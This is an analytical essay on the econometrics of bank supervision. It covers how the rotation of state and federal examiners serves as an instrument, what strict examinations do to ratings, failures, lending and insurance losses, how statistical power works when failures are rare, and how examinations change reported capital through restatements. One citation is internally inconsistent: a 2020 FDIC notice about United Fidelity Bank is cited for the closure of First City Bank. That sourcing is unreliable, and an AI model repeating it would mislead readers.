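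Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A bank's rating therefore tends to worsen after a federal exam and partly recover after a state one. The gap between federal and state ratings is largest for the management score, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

A different comparison gives a similar result. When the rotation began, banks went from having federal examiners for every exam to having them for every other exam. Their ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar national banks and thrifts, which had no such change.

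The gap also widens when the local economy is weak, by about 0.065 points for a one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state examiners go easier on banks to protect local jobs and lending, and that some state agencies also lack trained staff. They find no sign that examiners are lenient because they hope to work for a bank later.

In a letter about an earlier draft of the study, the state supervisors' national association objected that the two agencies share their findings and often examine a bank together (CSBS 2012). Both agencies settle the rating in a joint examination, so a researcher can't attribute it to the agency that led. This is a fair description, but it mostly suggests that the estimate of 0.095 is too low, because ratings should differ less when both agencies influence them. The results also hold when the economists leave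 out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which usually have joint examinations.

CSBS also objected, more persuasively, that the economists assumed the harsher rating was the right one. Agarwal and colleagues respond with evidence that banks were more likely to become "problem banks" later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. But a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so this evidence itself depends partly on examiners' opinions. The rotation is convincing evidence about which examiners are stricter, but it can't establish the right level of strictness.

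### Who was due a federal examiner in September 2008?

Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner used the rotation as an instrument in *Supervising Failing Banks* (October 2025). They studied about 3,600 state-chartered banks that had qualified for the rotation before the crisis. They count a bank as strictly supervised if a federal agency led at least one of its examinations in the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

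Comparing strictly supervised banks with the rest would suffer from selection bias, since federal examiners go to troubled banks. The instrument is instead whether a bank's last four examinations alternated between state and federal examiners, with the state leading the most recent one. For example, two neighbouring banks might both be examined in January 2008, one by the state and the other by the FDIC. On an 18-month cycle, both are due again in July 2009, in the same economy, but the FDIC now examines the first bank and the state examines the second.

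The schedule predicted federal visits extremely well. Its F-statistic is about 6,600, compared with the 23.1 required in the study of supervisory hours by Eisenbach and colleagues. With a single instrument, this means that the schedule's estimated effect on who led the examination is roughly 80 times its standard error.

The banks due a federal examination also looked like the others at the end of 2007. Both groups had an average rating of 1.58, equity of about 11% of assets, and bad loans of 1.2% of all loans. Correia and colleagues compared nine characteristics and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. But this comparison can't detect differences in losses that banks were hiding.

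The comparison group also has a small problem. As the economists describe it, it includes eligible banks whose examinations hadn't strictly alternated, and there may have been a reason they hadn't. It would be cleaner to take only banks with four alternating examinations and compare those due a federal visit with those due a state one.

### What changed at these banks

The table shows the effects of an early federal examination, estimated with the instrument. Most outcomes cover autumn 2008 to the end of 2013.

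| Outcome | Average for all banks | Effect of an early federal examination |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2.05 | 0.22 worse |
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| Number of examinations | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| Chance of public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Growth in lending | 14% | −5.8 points |

The effect on ratings is more than twice the usual gap between federal and state examiners. It also lasted until 2014, even though many of the other banks were due their own federal examination from early 2010. The economists think it lasted because examiners had too little time and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank that got a bad rating early stayed under scrutiny. The study therefore compares meeting a strict examiner early in the crisis with meeting one later, or in some cases not at all.

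The estimated effect on enforcement is probably too large, because Correia and colleagues had data only on federal enforcement actions. If a state examiner found the same problem and the state issued its own order, the bank would count as having had none.

Strictly supervised banks also paid smaller dividends. The estimated total reduction is 1.4% of their mid-2008 assets, but this is probably too large as well. In the same data, the average bank paid out 11% of its assets in dividends over these five and a half years, but the study's income figures imply that it earned only about 4%. American banks report dividends as running totals for the calendar year, so adding up the four quarterly figures counts the early payments several times. If that happened here, the true reduction is nearer 0.5%.

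The effect on failures is the most striking. If half of the banks had an early federal examination, the estimate implies that about 5.0% of those banks failed, compared with 1.8% of the others. Early federal examinations would then account for almost half of the roughly 120 failures in the sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2-point difference runs from about 1.9 to 4.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

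A federal examiner can't simply shut a state bank, because that is up to the state that chartered it. But examiners can make a bank admit its losses, and its capital may then fall below the legal minimum. Correia and colleagues infer that some banks were in bad enough shape to be closed by one examiner's standards but stayed open by another's. (They also show that supervisors nearly always choose the date of a closure and that banks often restate their accounts after an examination.)

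This result and Eisenbach and colleagues' finding that more supervisory hours make failure less likely could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Supervision before a crisis can stop a bank from making bad loans, while strictness during a crisis reveals loans that have already gone bad. A failure caused by strictness isn't necessarily harmful if the bank was already insolvent. Correia and colleagues say they can't tell whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few.

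Lending grew by 5.8 percentage points less at strictly supervised banks. Some of this slowdown may be good, because a bank that has to admit its losses is less likely to keep lending to borrowers who can't repay. But business lending also grew less, and business loans had lower default rates than property loans, so some sound borrowers probably lost credit too. Granja and Leuz found the opposite, that lending rose under stricter supervisors, while Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of federal examiners on loan growth over 1996–2010 as a whole. Strictness may restrict lending mainly when banks have large losses to admit.

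By the end of 2018, the estimated gap in lending was half a percentage point, but the confidence interval runs from about −6 to +5 points, so lending may not have recovered. The lending figures also leave out banks that had failed or merged by then.

### The estimates without the instrument

The instrument makes little difference here, unlike in the study of supervisory hours, where the estimated benefit appeared only with an instrument. Without the instrument, an early federal examination is associated with a rating 0.24 points worse and a chance of failure 2.5 percentage points higher. With it, the differences are 0.22 points and 3.2 percentage points. Correia and colleagues suggest that selection bias was small because federal examiners were too busy to take on many examinations that weren't already scheduled.

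This is plausible, but the two estimates would be fairly close in any case. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in early federal visits that the instrument explains, after allowing for the control variables. Then

$$\hat\beta_{\text{without}}=R^2\,\hat\beta_{\text{with}}+(1-R^2)\,\hat\beta_{\text{unscheduled}}$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{unscheduled}}$ comes from the variation in visits that the schedule doesn't explain. An F-statistic of 6,600 with 3,600 banks implies an $R^2$ of roughly $6{,}600/(6{,}600+3{,}600)$, or 65%. About two thirds of the simple estimate therefore comes from the same variation as the instrumental one.

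Federal examiners most likely visited many of the failing banks regardless of the schedule. Among the 116 failed banks that the economists could analyse, the F-statistic is only 16.3. It should be lower in a smaller sample, but it would still have been well over 100 if the schedule had predicted federal visits as well at these banks as at the rest. There were too few failing banks to affect the overall comparison much.

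### Does the schedule matter only through strictness?

An instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. The rotation comes close to meeting this condition if the treatment is an early examination led by a federal agency, but it is harder to defend as an instrument for strictness. Banks with an early federal visit also had more examinations, and these lasted about four days longer on average. Federal examiners may also have had more experience with failing banks in other states. Because hours $h$ rose along with strictness $s$, the 3.2 points can't be attributed to $s$ alone.

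The other difficulty is that the schedule also determines which examiner a bank had last. Rotating banks due a strict federal examiner after September 2008 had just had a more lenient state one, and vice versa, so the study compares banks that had the two kinds of examination in opposite orders. If a strict examination in 2007 made a bank clean up its lending and so reduced its chance of failing by half a percentage point, the banks that missed that examination would have failed more often even without an early federal visit. The true effect of that visit would then be closer to 2.7 points than 3.2.

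This bias is probably small, because federal examiners have only a slight effect on banks' accounts in normal times. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reported share of loans that were bad was only 0.04 percentage points higher after a federal examination than after a state one. But the bias would exaggerate the effect on failures, and the balance test can't rule it out.

### Could a federal visit mean gentler treatment?

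Federal examiners are stricter on average, but the estimate also assumes that they are not more lenient than state examiners at any bank, an assumption economists call monotonicity. Suppose a federal examiner would be stricter than a state examiner at 30 of 100 banks, more lenient at 10, and no different at the other 60. Suppose also that strictness raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points at the 30 banks and by 30 points at the 10. Sending federal examiners to all 100 banks would cause three failures in the first group and prevent three in the second. A researcher would find that federal visits had no effect on failures, even though strictness makes failure more likely at the 40 banks where the examiners differ.

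Agarwal and colleagues estimated the gap between federal and state ratings separately for each state. Federal examiners appear stricter in most states, but in a few, state examiners may be at least as strict. Even where federal examiners are stricter on average, an individual state examiner may be tougher than the federal examiner who conducts the next exam.

The assumption is therefore unlikely to hold exactly, but a few exceptions would matter little unless strictness had an unusually large effect at those banks. A good test would be to repeat the analysis without the states where the gap is close to zero. If strictness is what matters, the effects should get larger. The problem also disappears if the aim is only to measure the effect of a federal visit, because it is hard to imagine a bank that would see a federal examiner early only if it were not scheduled to.

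### Did strictness save the insurance fund money?

Among banks that failed, those with an early federal examination failed 432 days sooner. The deposit insurance fund lost an average of 22% of a failed bank's assets, and an early federal examination reduced that loss by an estimated 9.2 percentage points. Correia and colleagues present this as the main benefit of strictness, to weigh against the loss of credit.

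The evidence for this result is much weaker than for the others. The estimate comes from 116 banks and a fairly weak instrument, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Without the instrument, the estimated reduction is 4.9 points.

There is also a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve, which is that strictness changed which banks failed. Let $C$ be the cost of a failure and let $F$ equal 1 if the bank fails, with 1 in brackets for strict supervision and 0 for lenient. The comparison is

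$$E[C(1)\mid F(1)=1]-E[C(0)\mid F(0)=1]$$

The two terms describe different sets of banks. Suppose that under lenient examiners 18 of 1,000 equally large banks fail, and each failure costs the fund 25% of the bank's assets. Under strict examiners the same 18 fail at the same cost, along with 32 healthier banks that cost the fund 17% each. The average loss per failure falls from 25% to about 20%, even though no bank's failure costs less than before and the fund's total losses more than double.

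The economists recognise that strict examiners probably closed healthier banks, and list this as one reason for the lower cost of each failure. This means that the lower cost isn't a saving for the fund. Suppose again that half of the banks had an early federal examination and that all banks were the same size. The estimates then imply losses of about 20% of assets at failed banks in the strict group and 29% in the lenient one. Multiplying these by the failure rates of 5.0% and 1.8% gives losses of about 1.0% of the strict group's total assets and 0.5% of the lenient group's. By this rough calculation, strictness raised the fund's total losses up to the end of 2013.

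Strictness may still have saved money at banks that would have failed anyway. If strictness never prevents a failure, these banks make up 1.8/5.0, or 36%, of the failures in the strict group, but nobody knows which ones they are. Strictness saved a great deal at these banks if they were the cheapest failures, but it may have saved nothing if they were the most expensive.

Correia and colleagues also calculate that closing banks sooner could explain up to a third of the lower cost, but this calculation seems to have the wrong sign. In the regression behind it, banks that failed later cost the fund less, and the estimated benefit of strictness rises from 9 to 12 points when they hold the time of failure fixed. Earlier closure therefore seems to have made failures more expensive, possibly because failed banks attracted far fewer bidders in 2009–2011 than in the following three years.

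### Which banks do these results describe?

Like any estimate from an instrument, this one is a local effect, which means it applies only to banks where the schedule decided whether a federal examiner came early. Some banks were visibly in trouble and would have had an early federal visit under either schedule. Those banks contribute nothing to the estimate, and neither do banks that wouldn't have had an early federal visit under either one. Researchers can't tell which group a particular bank belongs to, because they see what happened under only one schedule.

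The results therefore mostly concern banks that were not obviously failing when the crisis began. All were state-chartered, more than five years old and rated 1 or 2, with less than $10 billion in assets. Most were far below that size limit, with typical assets of about $135 million.

These results also come from a crisis in which property loans went bad. Correia and colleagues find that an early federal examination raised the chance of failure by 4.3 percentage points at banks in areas where house prices did worst, and by 2.1 points elsewhere. They conclude that the overall effect comes mainly from the harder-hit areas. But the average failure rate was also higher in those areas, at 5.7% compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Relative to these rates, the effect was larger in the less affected areas.

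In a calm year, few banks with good ratings have losses large enough to close them, so a strict examiner would probably cause far fewer failures. The effect might also differ in another kind of crisis. Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble in 2023 because interest rates rose, and an examiner who is good at finding bad loans might not have been much stricter about interest-rate risk.

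## How can an effect on failures be seen when failures are rare and late?

The study of rotating examiners could detect an effect on bank failures because about 120 of its 3,600 banks failed during the crisis it covered. Calmer years usually have far too few failures for this, so researchers often study more common signs of trouble, which are easier to measure but matter less.

### How much data does a study need?

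Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose a researcher compares $n$ bank-years of light supervision with $n$ bank-years of close supervision, where a bank-year is one bank observed for one year. The true yearly failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The observed gap between them varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

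A 5% test treats the gap as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. To pass the test that often, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. Setting $p_1-p_2$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

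The holding companies that Eisenbach and colleagues studied failed at a rate of 0.5% a year. To detect supervision that halves this rate, a study needs about 9,400 bank-years in each group, but their whole dataset has only 5,445. Severe stress is more common, at 5.3% a year, so a study needs only about 850 bank-years in each group to detect a halving.

If the eight American banking companies that matter most to the world's financial system were split evenly between two study groups, each group would gain four bank-years of data a year. At that rate, a study of failures would take more than 2,300 years, and a study of severe stress more than 200.

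The number of failures matters much more than the number of banks. When failures are rare and supervision cuts them by a proportion $r$, the total number of failures that a study needs in its two groups is roughly

$$7.85\times\frac{(2-r)^2}{r^2}$$

The formula no longer contains the failure rate. Detecting a halving takes about 70 events, whether they are failures or cases of severe stress. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, prove a more general version of this result. In one illustration, they kept the number of rare events at 100 while increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000, and the power of the test levelled off well below 100%.

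Detecting a smaller effect takes far more failures. It takes about 250 failures to detect a 30% cut and about 640 failures to detect a 20% cut, which is more than the United States has had since 2000.

These figures also assume that every bank in one group gets close supervision and no bank in the other does. If a lottery or legal cut-off changes supervision at only a share $\pi$ of banks, the difference in outcomes between the groups is multiplied by $\pi$ and the required sample by $1/\pi^2$. In the federal trial of workplace inspections, random selection had raised the inspection rate by 54 percentage points by the third year. If a lottery changed bank supervision by the same amount, the required sample would rise from 9,400 bank-years to about 32,000.

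A study needs fewer banks if it includes only those already in danger of failing. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) identifies such banks from public accounts going back to 1863. A bank in the worst 5% both for its risk of insolvency and for its reliance on expensive funding that is likely to be withdrawn has a more than 25% chance of failing within three years. At a failure rate of 25%, a researcher could detect a halving with about 150 banks in each group. But few banks are that weak at any one time, and supervisors would be very reluctant to leave half of them alone. Researchers would also learn little about healthy banks.

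### Failures come in waves

The sample-size formula assumes that banks fail independently, which they clearly don't. The table shows the number of American failures by period. The figures up to 2025 come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas*.

| Period | Failures | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 32 | 4 |
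| 2008–2014 | 499 | 71 |
| 2015–2022 | 29 | 4 |
| 2023–2025 | 9 | 3 |
| 2026, to November 27 | 7 | |

Seven of these 27 years account for 87% of the failures, so a study's ability to detect an effect depends heavily on which years it covers. Of the 8,395 insured banks open at the end of 2008, 397 failed in the next three years, according to *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026), a statistics paper that uses these banks as a test case. At that rate, a study with about 960 banks in each group could detect a halving of failures. At the 2015–2022 rate, a researcher who could assign close supervision to half the banks in the country would need about 26 years to detect the same effect.

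Clustering does less damage if both groups are equally exposed to the same shocks. When property prices collapse, they raise failures in both groups, and comparing the groups removes much of the shared rise. But in many natural experiments the affected banks share a region, as the thrifts in the Little Rock district did, or a size or type of business. If $m$ banks in one group share shocks that the other group doesn't, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ bank-years contain only as much information as

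$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the group consists of 940 banks in one region, observed for ten years. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces its 9,400 bank-years to the equivalent of about 900. Even that is generous, because the formula treats each year as a fresh draw and bad years tend to come in a row.

A second problem, which even a perfect lottery would not solve, is that the effect of supervision may differ from one crisis to the next. If the effect has variance $\sigma_\tau^2$ across crises, an estimate of the average effect based on $C$ crises has a variance of at least $\sigma_\tau^2/C$, however many banks each crisis contains. FRED's figures show only two big waves of bank failures since 1988, which peaked in 1989 and 2010. The sample size for predicting the effect of supervision in the next crisis is therefore closer to two than to the roughly 2,200 banks that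 failed in that time.

Recent bank failures are too few to show much about the effect of supervision. Two banks failed in 2024, two in 2025 and seven in 2026, the most since 2017 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seven U.S. Banks Had Failed by Nov. 27, Highest Since 2017*). The seventh bank to fail in 2026, United Fidelity Bank of Indiana (Duster, 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*), had $5.9 billion in assets (Ehsan, 2026, *A $5.9 Billion Bank Failed on Black Friday*).

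The rise is only weak evidence that banks have become riskier, and even weaker evidence that the cuts in supervision that began in late 2025 are the reason. From 2015 to 2025, an average of 3.5 banks failed each year. If failures came independently at that rate, about one year in sixteen would have seven or more by chance. Since failures cluster, such years should be more common than that.

### Years can pass before supervision makes a visible difference

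Banks usually fail slowly. According to *Supervising Failing Banks*, the ratio of equity to assets at a typical failing bank falls by about 7 percentage points over its last five years. The decisions that cause the losses come even earlier. Correia, Luck and Verner find that failing banks typically go through a boom and bust in the decade before failure, and that the losses often follow a period of rapid lending. Supervisors who want to prevent a failure may therefore have to act while the bank still looks successful.

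Suppose a bank starts making risky property loans in 2026. If examiners visit every 18 months, they first see the loans after nine months on average. They may need a second visit to be sure there is a problem, and the bank may then take a year to tighten its standards. The old loans stay on its books until borrowers repay them. The examiners' work has no visible result until 2032, when property prices fall and the bank survives.

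Sometimes the delay is much longer. First City Bank had been in financial difficulty since 2009 when Florida closed it in October 2020, according to the FDIC's *United Fidelity Bank, fsb, Evansville, Indiana, Assumes All of the Deposits* (2020). A study that followed the bank for five years from 2009 would have counted it as a survivor.

Eisenbach and colleagues compare supervisory hours in one year with distress in the next. This can capture fast effects, such as when supervisors make a bank raise capital or sell a risky investment, but it misses most of what happens in the property example, so their estimates could understate the long-run benefit of supervision. A longer follow-up is harder to interpret because banks merge or change supervisors, and banks in the comparison group eventually get the same treatment, as many did in the study of rotating examiners.

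Repairs can also make a bank look worse at first. It may have to set money aside for losses, turn down loans that look profitable and hire people to check its lending. Eisenbach and colleagues find that more supervision makes unusually high running costs more likely. A successful repair could easily look like harm in a study that measured average profits or costs over a short period.

A study can also miss the benefit of supervision because no downturn occurs while it is running. Suppose close supervision costs a bank 0.1% of its assets in an ordinary year and saves it 2% in a downturn, and that each year has a 10% chance of a downturn. The average gain is $0.1\times2-0.9\times0.1=0.11$% of assets a year, so supervision is worth having. But the chance that a five-year study contains no downturn is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Such a study would find only the cost, and adding more banks would make the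 researcher more certain that supervision was not worth having.

There is some evidence that timing matters. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 level of supervisory resources from 2007 on. In the simulation, the probability of severe stress falls by about 2.5 percentage points in 2007 and 2008, compared with an average of 0.8 points over 2007–2013. The early effect is larger partly because the staff shortage was greatest then. Their main results also hold without 2008 and 2009, but this does not show whether they hold in calm years, because the data still include 2010 and 2011, when 245 banks failed.

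### What can stand in for failure?

Eisenbach and colleagues say that failures are the most meaningful events for supervisors, but because failures are so rare, they also use severe stress and very low profits as outcomes. The best substitute is both common enough to study and closely linked to failure, but these two aims conflict.

Severe stress is about ten times as common as failure, so a study can detect a much weaker effect on it with the same amount of data. If supervision halves failures but cuts severe stress by only 17%, detecting either effect takes about as much data as detecting the other.

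Severe stress is a less relevant outcome than failure, because most banks in severe stress survive. *Supervising Failing Banks* reports that a bank rated 4 has a 6% chance of failing within three years, and a bank rated 5 has a 30% chance. Supervision could therefore reduce severe stress a great deal by helping banks that would have survived anyway. Bad ratings also come late. In the five years before failure, failing banks had a good rating of 1 or 2 about half the time. Ratings predict failure extremely well within a year, but over longer periods they do worse than simple measures from a bank's accounts. Ratings also depend on how strict the examiner is.

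Very low profit partly avoids this last problem, because the figure comes from the bank. Eisenbach and colleagues define it as a return on assets in the lowest tenth of their data, or below about 0.1%. Detecting a halving in how often it occurs takes about 430 bank-years in each comparison group, which is still more than a century of data from the eight largest banking groups. But profit can be low because a bank has just honestly set aside enough money for its losses, and it can be high because of reckless lending that later brings the bank down.

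A researcher can measure the volatility of profits at every bank, including those that never get into trouble. *Supervising Failing banks* cites Hirtle and colleagues' finding that closely supervised banks are less volatile. The main weakness of this measure is that a bank can have steady profits because it takes a risk that rarely goes wrong. A bank that lends heavily against property may have smooth profits for ten years and disastrous losses in the eleventh. Volatility also takes several quarters of data to measure, and banks can smooth their reported profits by changing how much they set aside for losses.

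Market measures, such as share-price volatility or the extra interest that investors demand on a bank's bonds, are available every day. They also reduce the problem of lags, because investors can react to a repair before it affects the accounts. But most small banks have no traded shares or bonds. At large banks, investors may expect a government rescue and so demand little extra interest for risks that taxpayers would bear. The Basel Committee working paper *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* reports an argument that market data usefully add to what examiners know, even if the data are no better than supervisors' own assessments.

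Another option is to predict each bank's chance of failure from its accounts and use the prediction as the outcome. Kandrac and Schlusche did something like this to estimate how many thrifts failed because of the move to Dallas. The predictions can be very accurate. Correia, Luck and Verner report that when their model compares a modern bank that is about to fail with one that isn't, it gives the failing bank a higher risk 90–95% of the time.

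Good predictions aren't enough, however. If $S$ is the substitute and $F$ is failure, the method needs the relationship between them to be the same under both kinds of supervision:

$$P(F=1\mid S,\,D=1)=P(F=1\mid S,\,D=0)$$

This does not work if supervision prevents failures in ways that don't show up in the accounts, for example by getting a bank to replace a dishonest manager. It also does not work if examiners make a bank report losses that a lightly supervised bank would hide, because two banks with the same accounts would then have different actual losses.

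Outcomes that vary at every bank, such as average profits, contain far more information than a count of disasters. But when Eisenbach and colleagues replaced extreme outcomes with averages, the estimated effects of supervision became smaller or statistically insignificant. They conclude that supervision mostly affects the worst results. If so, switching to averages gives a researcher a more precise measurement of something that supervision hardly changes.

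Even failure is an imperfect outcome, because it partly reflects official decisions. The revised abstract of *Supervising Failing Banks* emphasises that supervisors usually make the decision to close a bank, and Tarullo notes that the government generally rescued large banks in the 2008 crisis. A researcher could reasonably choose severe stress as the main outcome, check it against one that doesn't depend on ratings, and report failures even if there are too few for a firm conclusion. The researcher should make this choice before seeing the results, because testing five independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result even if supervision has no effect.

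### What weak studies get wrong

When a study with little power finds no significant effect, it may simply have had too little data. Using the workload instrument, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that one extra unit of log hours lowers the yearly chance of failure by 0.3 percentage points. This is more than half of the average failure rate, but it isn't statistically significant. By a rough calculation from their figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.0 points to a rise of 0.4. The data are therefore compatible with a very large benefit as well as considerable harm, and don't show that hours have no effect on failures.

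A null result is informative only if its confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter. In the Californian study of workplace inspections, the interval excludes such effects on employment but not on sales.

Significant results from weak studies also tend to be too large. Suppose supervision halves a failure rate of 0.5%, so the true effect is 0.25 percentage points. A study with 3,000 bank-years in each group, a little more data than Eisenbach and colleagues had, has a standard error of about 0.16 points and a power of only 35%. The estimate is significant only if it is larger than 0.31 points. Every significant estimate in the right direction therefore overstates the effect, and the average one is about 0.42 points, or 1.7 times the true effect. This bias arises even if researchers do nothing wrong, as long as journals or readers pay more attention to significant results.

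This may help explain why Eisenbach and colleagues' significant estimates for failure exceed the average failure rate. With the two-year examination cycle as the instrument, the estimate is 1.3 percentage points. The overall average isn't quite the right comparison, because this estimate uses only about half of the data, apparently leaving out years without failures. But even if all of the failures were in that half, the failure rate there would be only about 1%. The size-rank instrument couldn't produce an estimate for failure, because only one of the companies that ranked among the largest in their districts failed.

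Exaggeration gets worse as the true effect gets smaller. If supervision cuts failures by only a fifth, or 0.1 points, the same study has about 9% power. The average significant estimate in the right direction is again about 0.42 points, now about four times the true effect. A reader who sees only that published figure can't tell whether supervision prevents half of all failures or a fifth of them.

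## Do inspections change the risk or only the measurement of it?

Supervisors help produce the numbers that researchers use to judge them. When an examiner makes a bank admit that some of its loans are bad, the bank's accounts become more accurate and its reported profits and capital fall, although its borrowers are no less able to repay than they were the day before.

Suppose two identical banks each report $10 million of capital but have $4 million of unreported losses, so each really has $6 million. A strict examiner makes the first bank write off the $4 million and cancel a $1 million dividend. A lenient examiner lets the second bank pay the same dividend and leave its losses unreported. The first bank now reports its true capital of $6 million, while the second reports $9 million but has only $5 million. Strictness left the first bank with $1 million more capital than the second, but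 a researcher who compares reported capital would conclude that it reduced the bank's capital by $3 million.

### Restatements after examinations

American banks file financial reports every quarter and can correct them later. *Supervising Failing Banks* matches original and corrected reports from 2007 to 2023 to confidential examination dates. The chance that a bank corrects its income or equity rises slightly in the two months before an examination, jumps when examiners arrive, and returns to normal about six months later.

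At weak banks, most of these corrections are for the worse. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure lowered their reported equity in 30% of cases and raised it in only 3%. Banks that survived lowered theirs in 3% of cases. (The study's figure for all banks together is 7%, which seems too high when so few banks fail, so the true contrast may be smaller.)

Banks might save up their corrections until an examination forces them to deal with the paperwork. Banks that alternate between state and federal examiners provide a test of this. They know well in advance when examiners are coming, yet they make more corrections after federal examinations than after state ones. In the natural experiment from the financial crisis, an early federal examination also made downward corrections to income 1.3 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 4.7%. Examiners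 therefore cause at least some of the corrections, though the banks might have admitted some of these losses later anyway.

Among banks that failed after 2007, equity fell by about 9% of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those 9 points followed restatements. Correia and colleagues conclude that restatements after examinations can explain up to half of the decline. This is an upper limit, because their chart appears to include every correction, whatever prompted it. The chart also adds up corrections over time, so it may count a loss more than once if a bank corrected several past quarters for it. But even half of those 4 points could mislead a study that uses capital as its outcome.

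Restatements can also reverse the apparent order of events. If examiners arrive in April and make a bank correct its March report to include a loss, the final data show the loss before the examiners came. A researcher could then conclude that the examiners were reacting to a loss they had uncovered themselves. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the reports as banks originally filed them.

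Making a bank admit its losses in a restatement can give supervisors the legal power to act, because they can take "prompt corrective action" only when the bank's reported capital is low enough. This measure makes the bank raise new capital and restricts its business. About a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced it, compared with almost none of the survivors. A study that ignored restatements altogether would miss part of how supervision reduces risk.

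### Who decides that a bank has failed?

Of the 557 commercial banks that failed from 2000 to 2023, 529 failed on a Friday. The deposit insurer prefers to close banks on that day because it then has the weekend to hand them over to a buyer. Between 1865 and 1935, when owners or frightened depositors usually determined the date, failures were spread about equally across weekdays. Modern failures are less likely to happen on a Friday if the bank has just lost more than a fifth of its deposits, presumably because officials can't wait.

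The Friday pattern shows that officials choose the day a bank closes, but not that they have much choice about the year, because a hopelessly insolvent bank would also close on a Friday. The higher failure rate among banks that had an early federal examination in the crisis is better evidence that strictness affects whether a bank closes at all.

A study that counts closures as harm can make a strict supervisor look dangerous. Suppose two supervisors each have 20 equally insolvent banks. The strict one closes all 20 within two years. The lenient one closes 8 during the five years of the study, another 7 fail afterwards, and 5 recover. The study counts 20 failures under the strict supervisor and 8 under the lenient one. With a longer follow-up, the counts would be 20 and 15. The remaining difference of 5 is a real effect of strictness, because those banks recovered when given more time. Whether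 giving them that time was wise depends on how much the insurer would have lost if they hadn't recovered.

Bank closures also do less damage than they once did. Other banks bought more than 500 of the 557 closed banks, usually taking on all the deposits. Since 2008, depositors with money above the insured limit have lost an average of 3 cents on the dollar, compared with more than 30 cents for depositors before federal insurance. Failures are still expensive for the insurer, so a researcher should count that cost as well as the number of closures.

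### How supervision distorts other outcomes

A strict examiner can raise or lower a bank's share of bad loans. The share rises when the bank reclassifies loans it had reported as sound, as the inspected Italian banks did, and falls when the bank writes off bad loans, which removes them from its books. After an examination, American banks within a year of failure lowered their figure for bad loans in 11% of cases and raised it in 9%. They raised their write-offs in 14% of cases and lowered them in 3%. Researchers can avoid both distortions by adding up all the eventual losses on the loans a bank held before the examination.

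Strict supervision tends to lower reported capital even when it raises true capital. An early federal examination reduced the average ratio of equity to assets by 0.3 percentage points, although the banks paid smaller dividends and so kept more of their money. Correia and colleagues infer that these banks had more true capital than the others, whose accounts hid more losses. They also cite James (1991), who found that failing banks with more reported capital tended to cause larger losses, because they had hidden more. The inference is plausible but could be wrong if strictness also cost banks money, for example by making them sell assets at a bad time. Nobody observes true capital, but one check is to subtract from each bank's reported capital the losses that later emerged on loans it already held.

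Ratings are especially easy to distort because supervisors assign them. A worse rating from a strict examiner isn't evidence that the bank is riskier. A model based on ratings can identify about 75% of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the others, but this overstates how well ratings predict failure, because supervisors influence both the rating and the closure. A fairer test would have a second examiner, who hasn't seen the first rating, rate banks in both groups.

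Measuring the *insurer's cost* as a total across all banks avoids the problem, described above, that strict supervisors may close healthier banks. But researchers usually divide the cost by the assets a bank reported when it failed, so an examination can change the ratio without changing the loss. If the insurer loses $20 million on a bank with $100 million of reported assets, the cost is 20%. If examiners had first made the bank write its assets down to $90 million, the same loss would be 22%. Dividing by assets from before the examination fixes this. However, for failures that the FDIC is still winding up, the cost includes the agency's own projection of future losses, so the agency partly determines this number too.

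A bank's share price is harder for supervisors to distort because investors set it, but investors rely on the bank's accounts. *Supervising Failing Banks* cites Badertscher and colleagues (2018), who found that share prices react when banks' quarterly reports become public. An examination that uncovers losses can therefore lower the share price without changing the bank's true condition, while hidden losses keep a lightly supervised bank's price too high. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring returns from before the examination until several years after it, which gives losses at lightly supervised banks time to come out. This doesn't solve the separate problem that shareholders can gain from risks the deposit insurer bears.

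### Finding more by looking harder

Examiners visit a bank in its final year every 177 days on average, compared with every 415 days for all banks, and they stay for 51 days instead of 31. They would probably find more problems at such a bank even if it had no more than any other.

Medical researchers call this surveillance bias. Blood clots in hospital patients are a common measure of the quality of care. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave more preventive treatment but had higher recorded clot rates. The hospitals that used scans least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that used them most diagnosed 13.5, according to MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*. Much of this gap probably comes from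 detection, because the better hospitals' extra preventive treatment is unlikely to have caused more clots. Some of it may be real, since doctors order more scans when more patients have symptoms.

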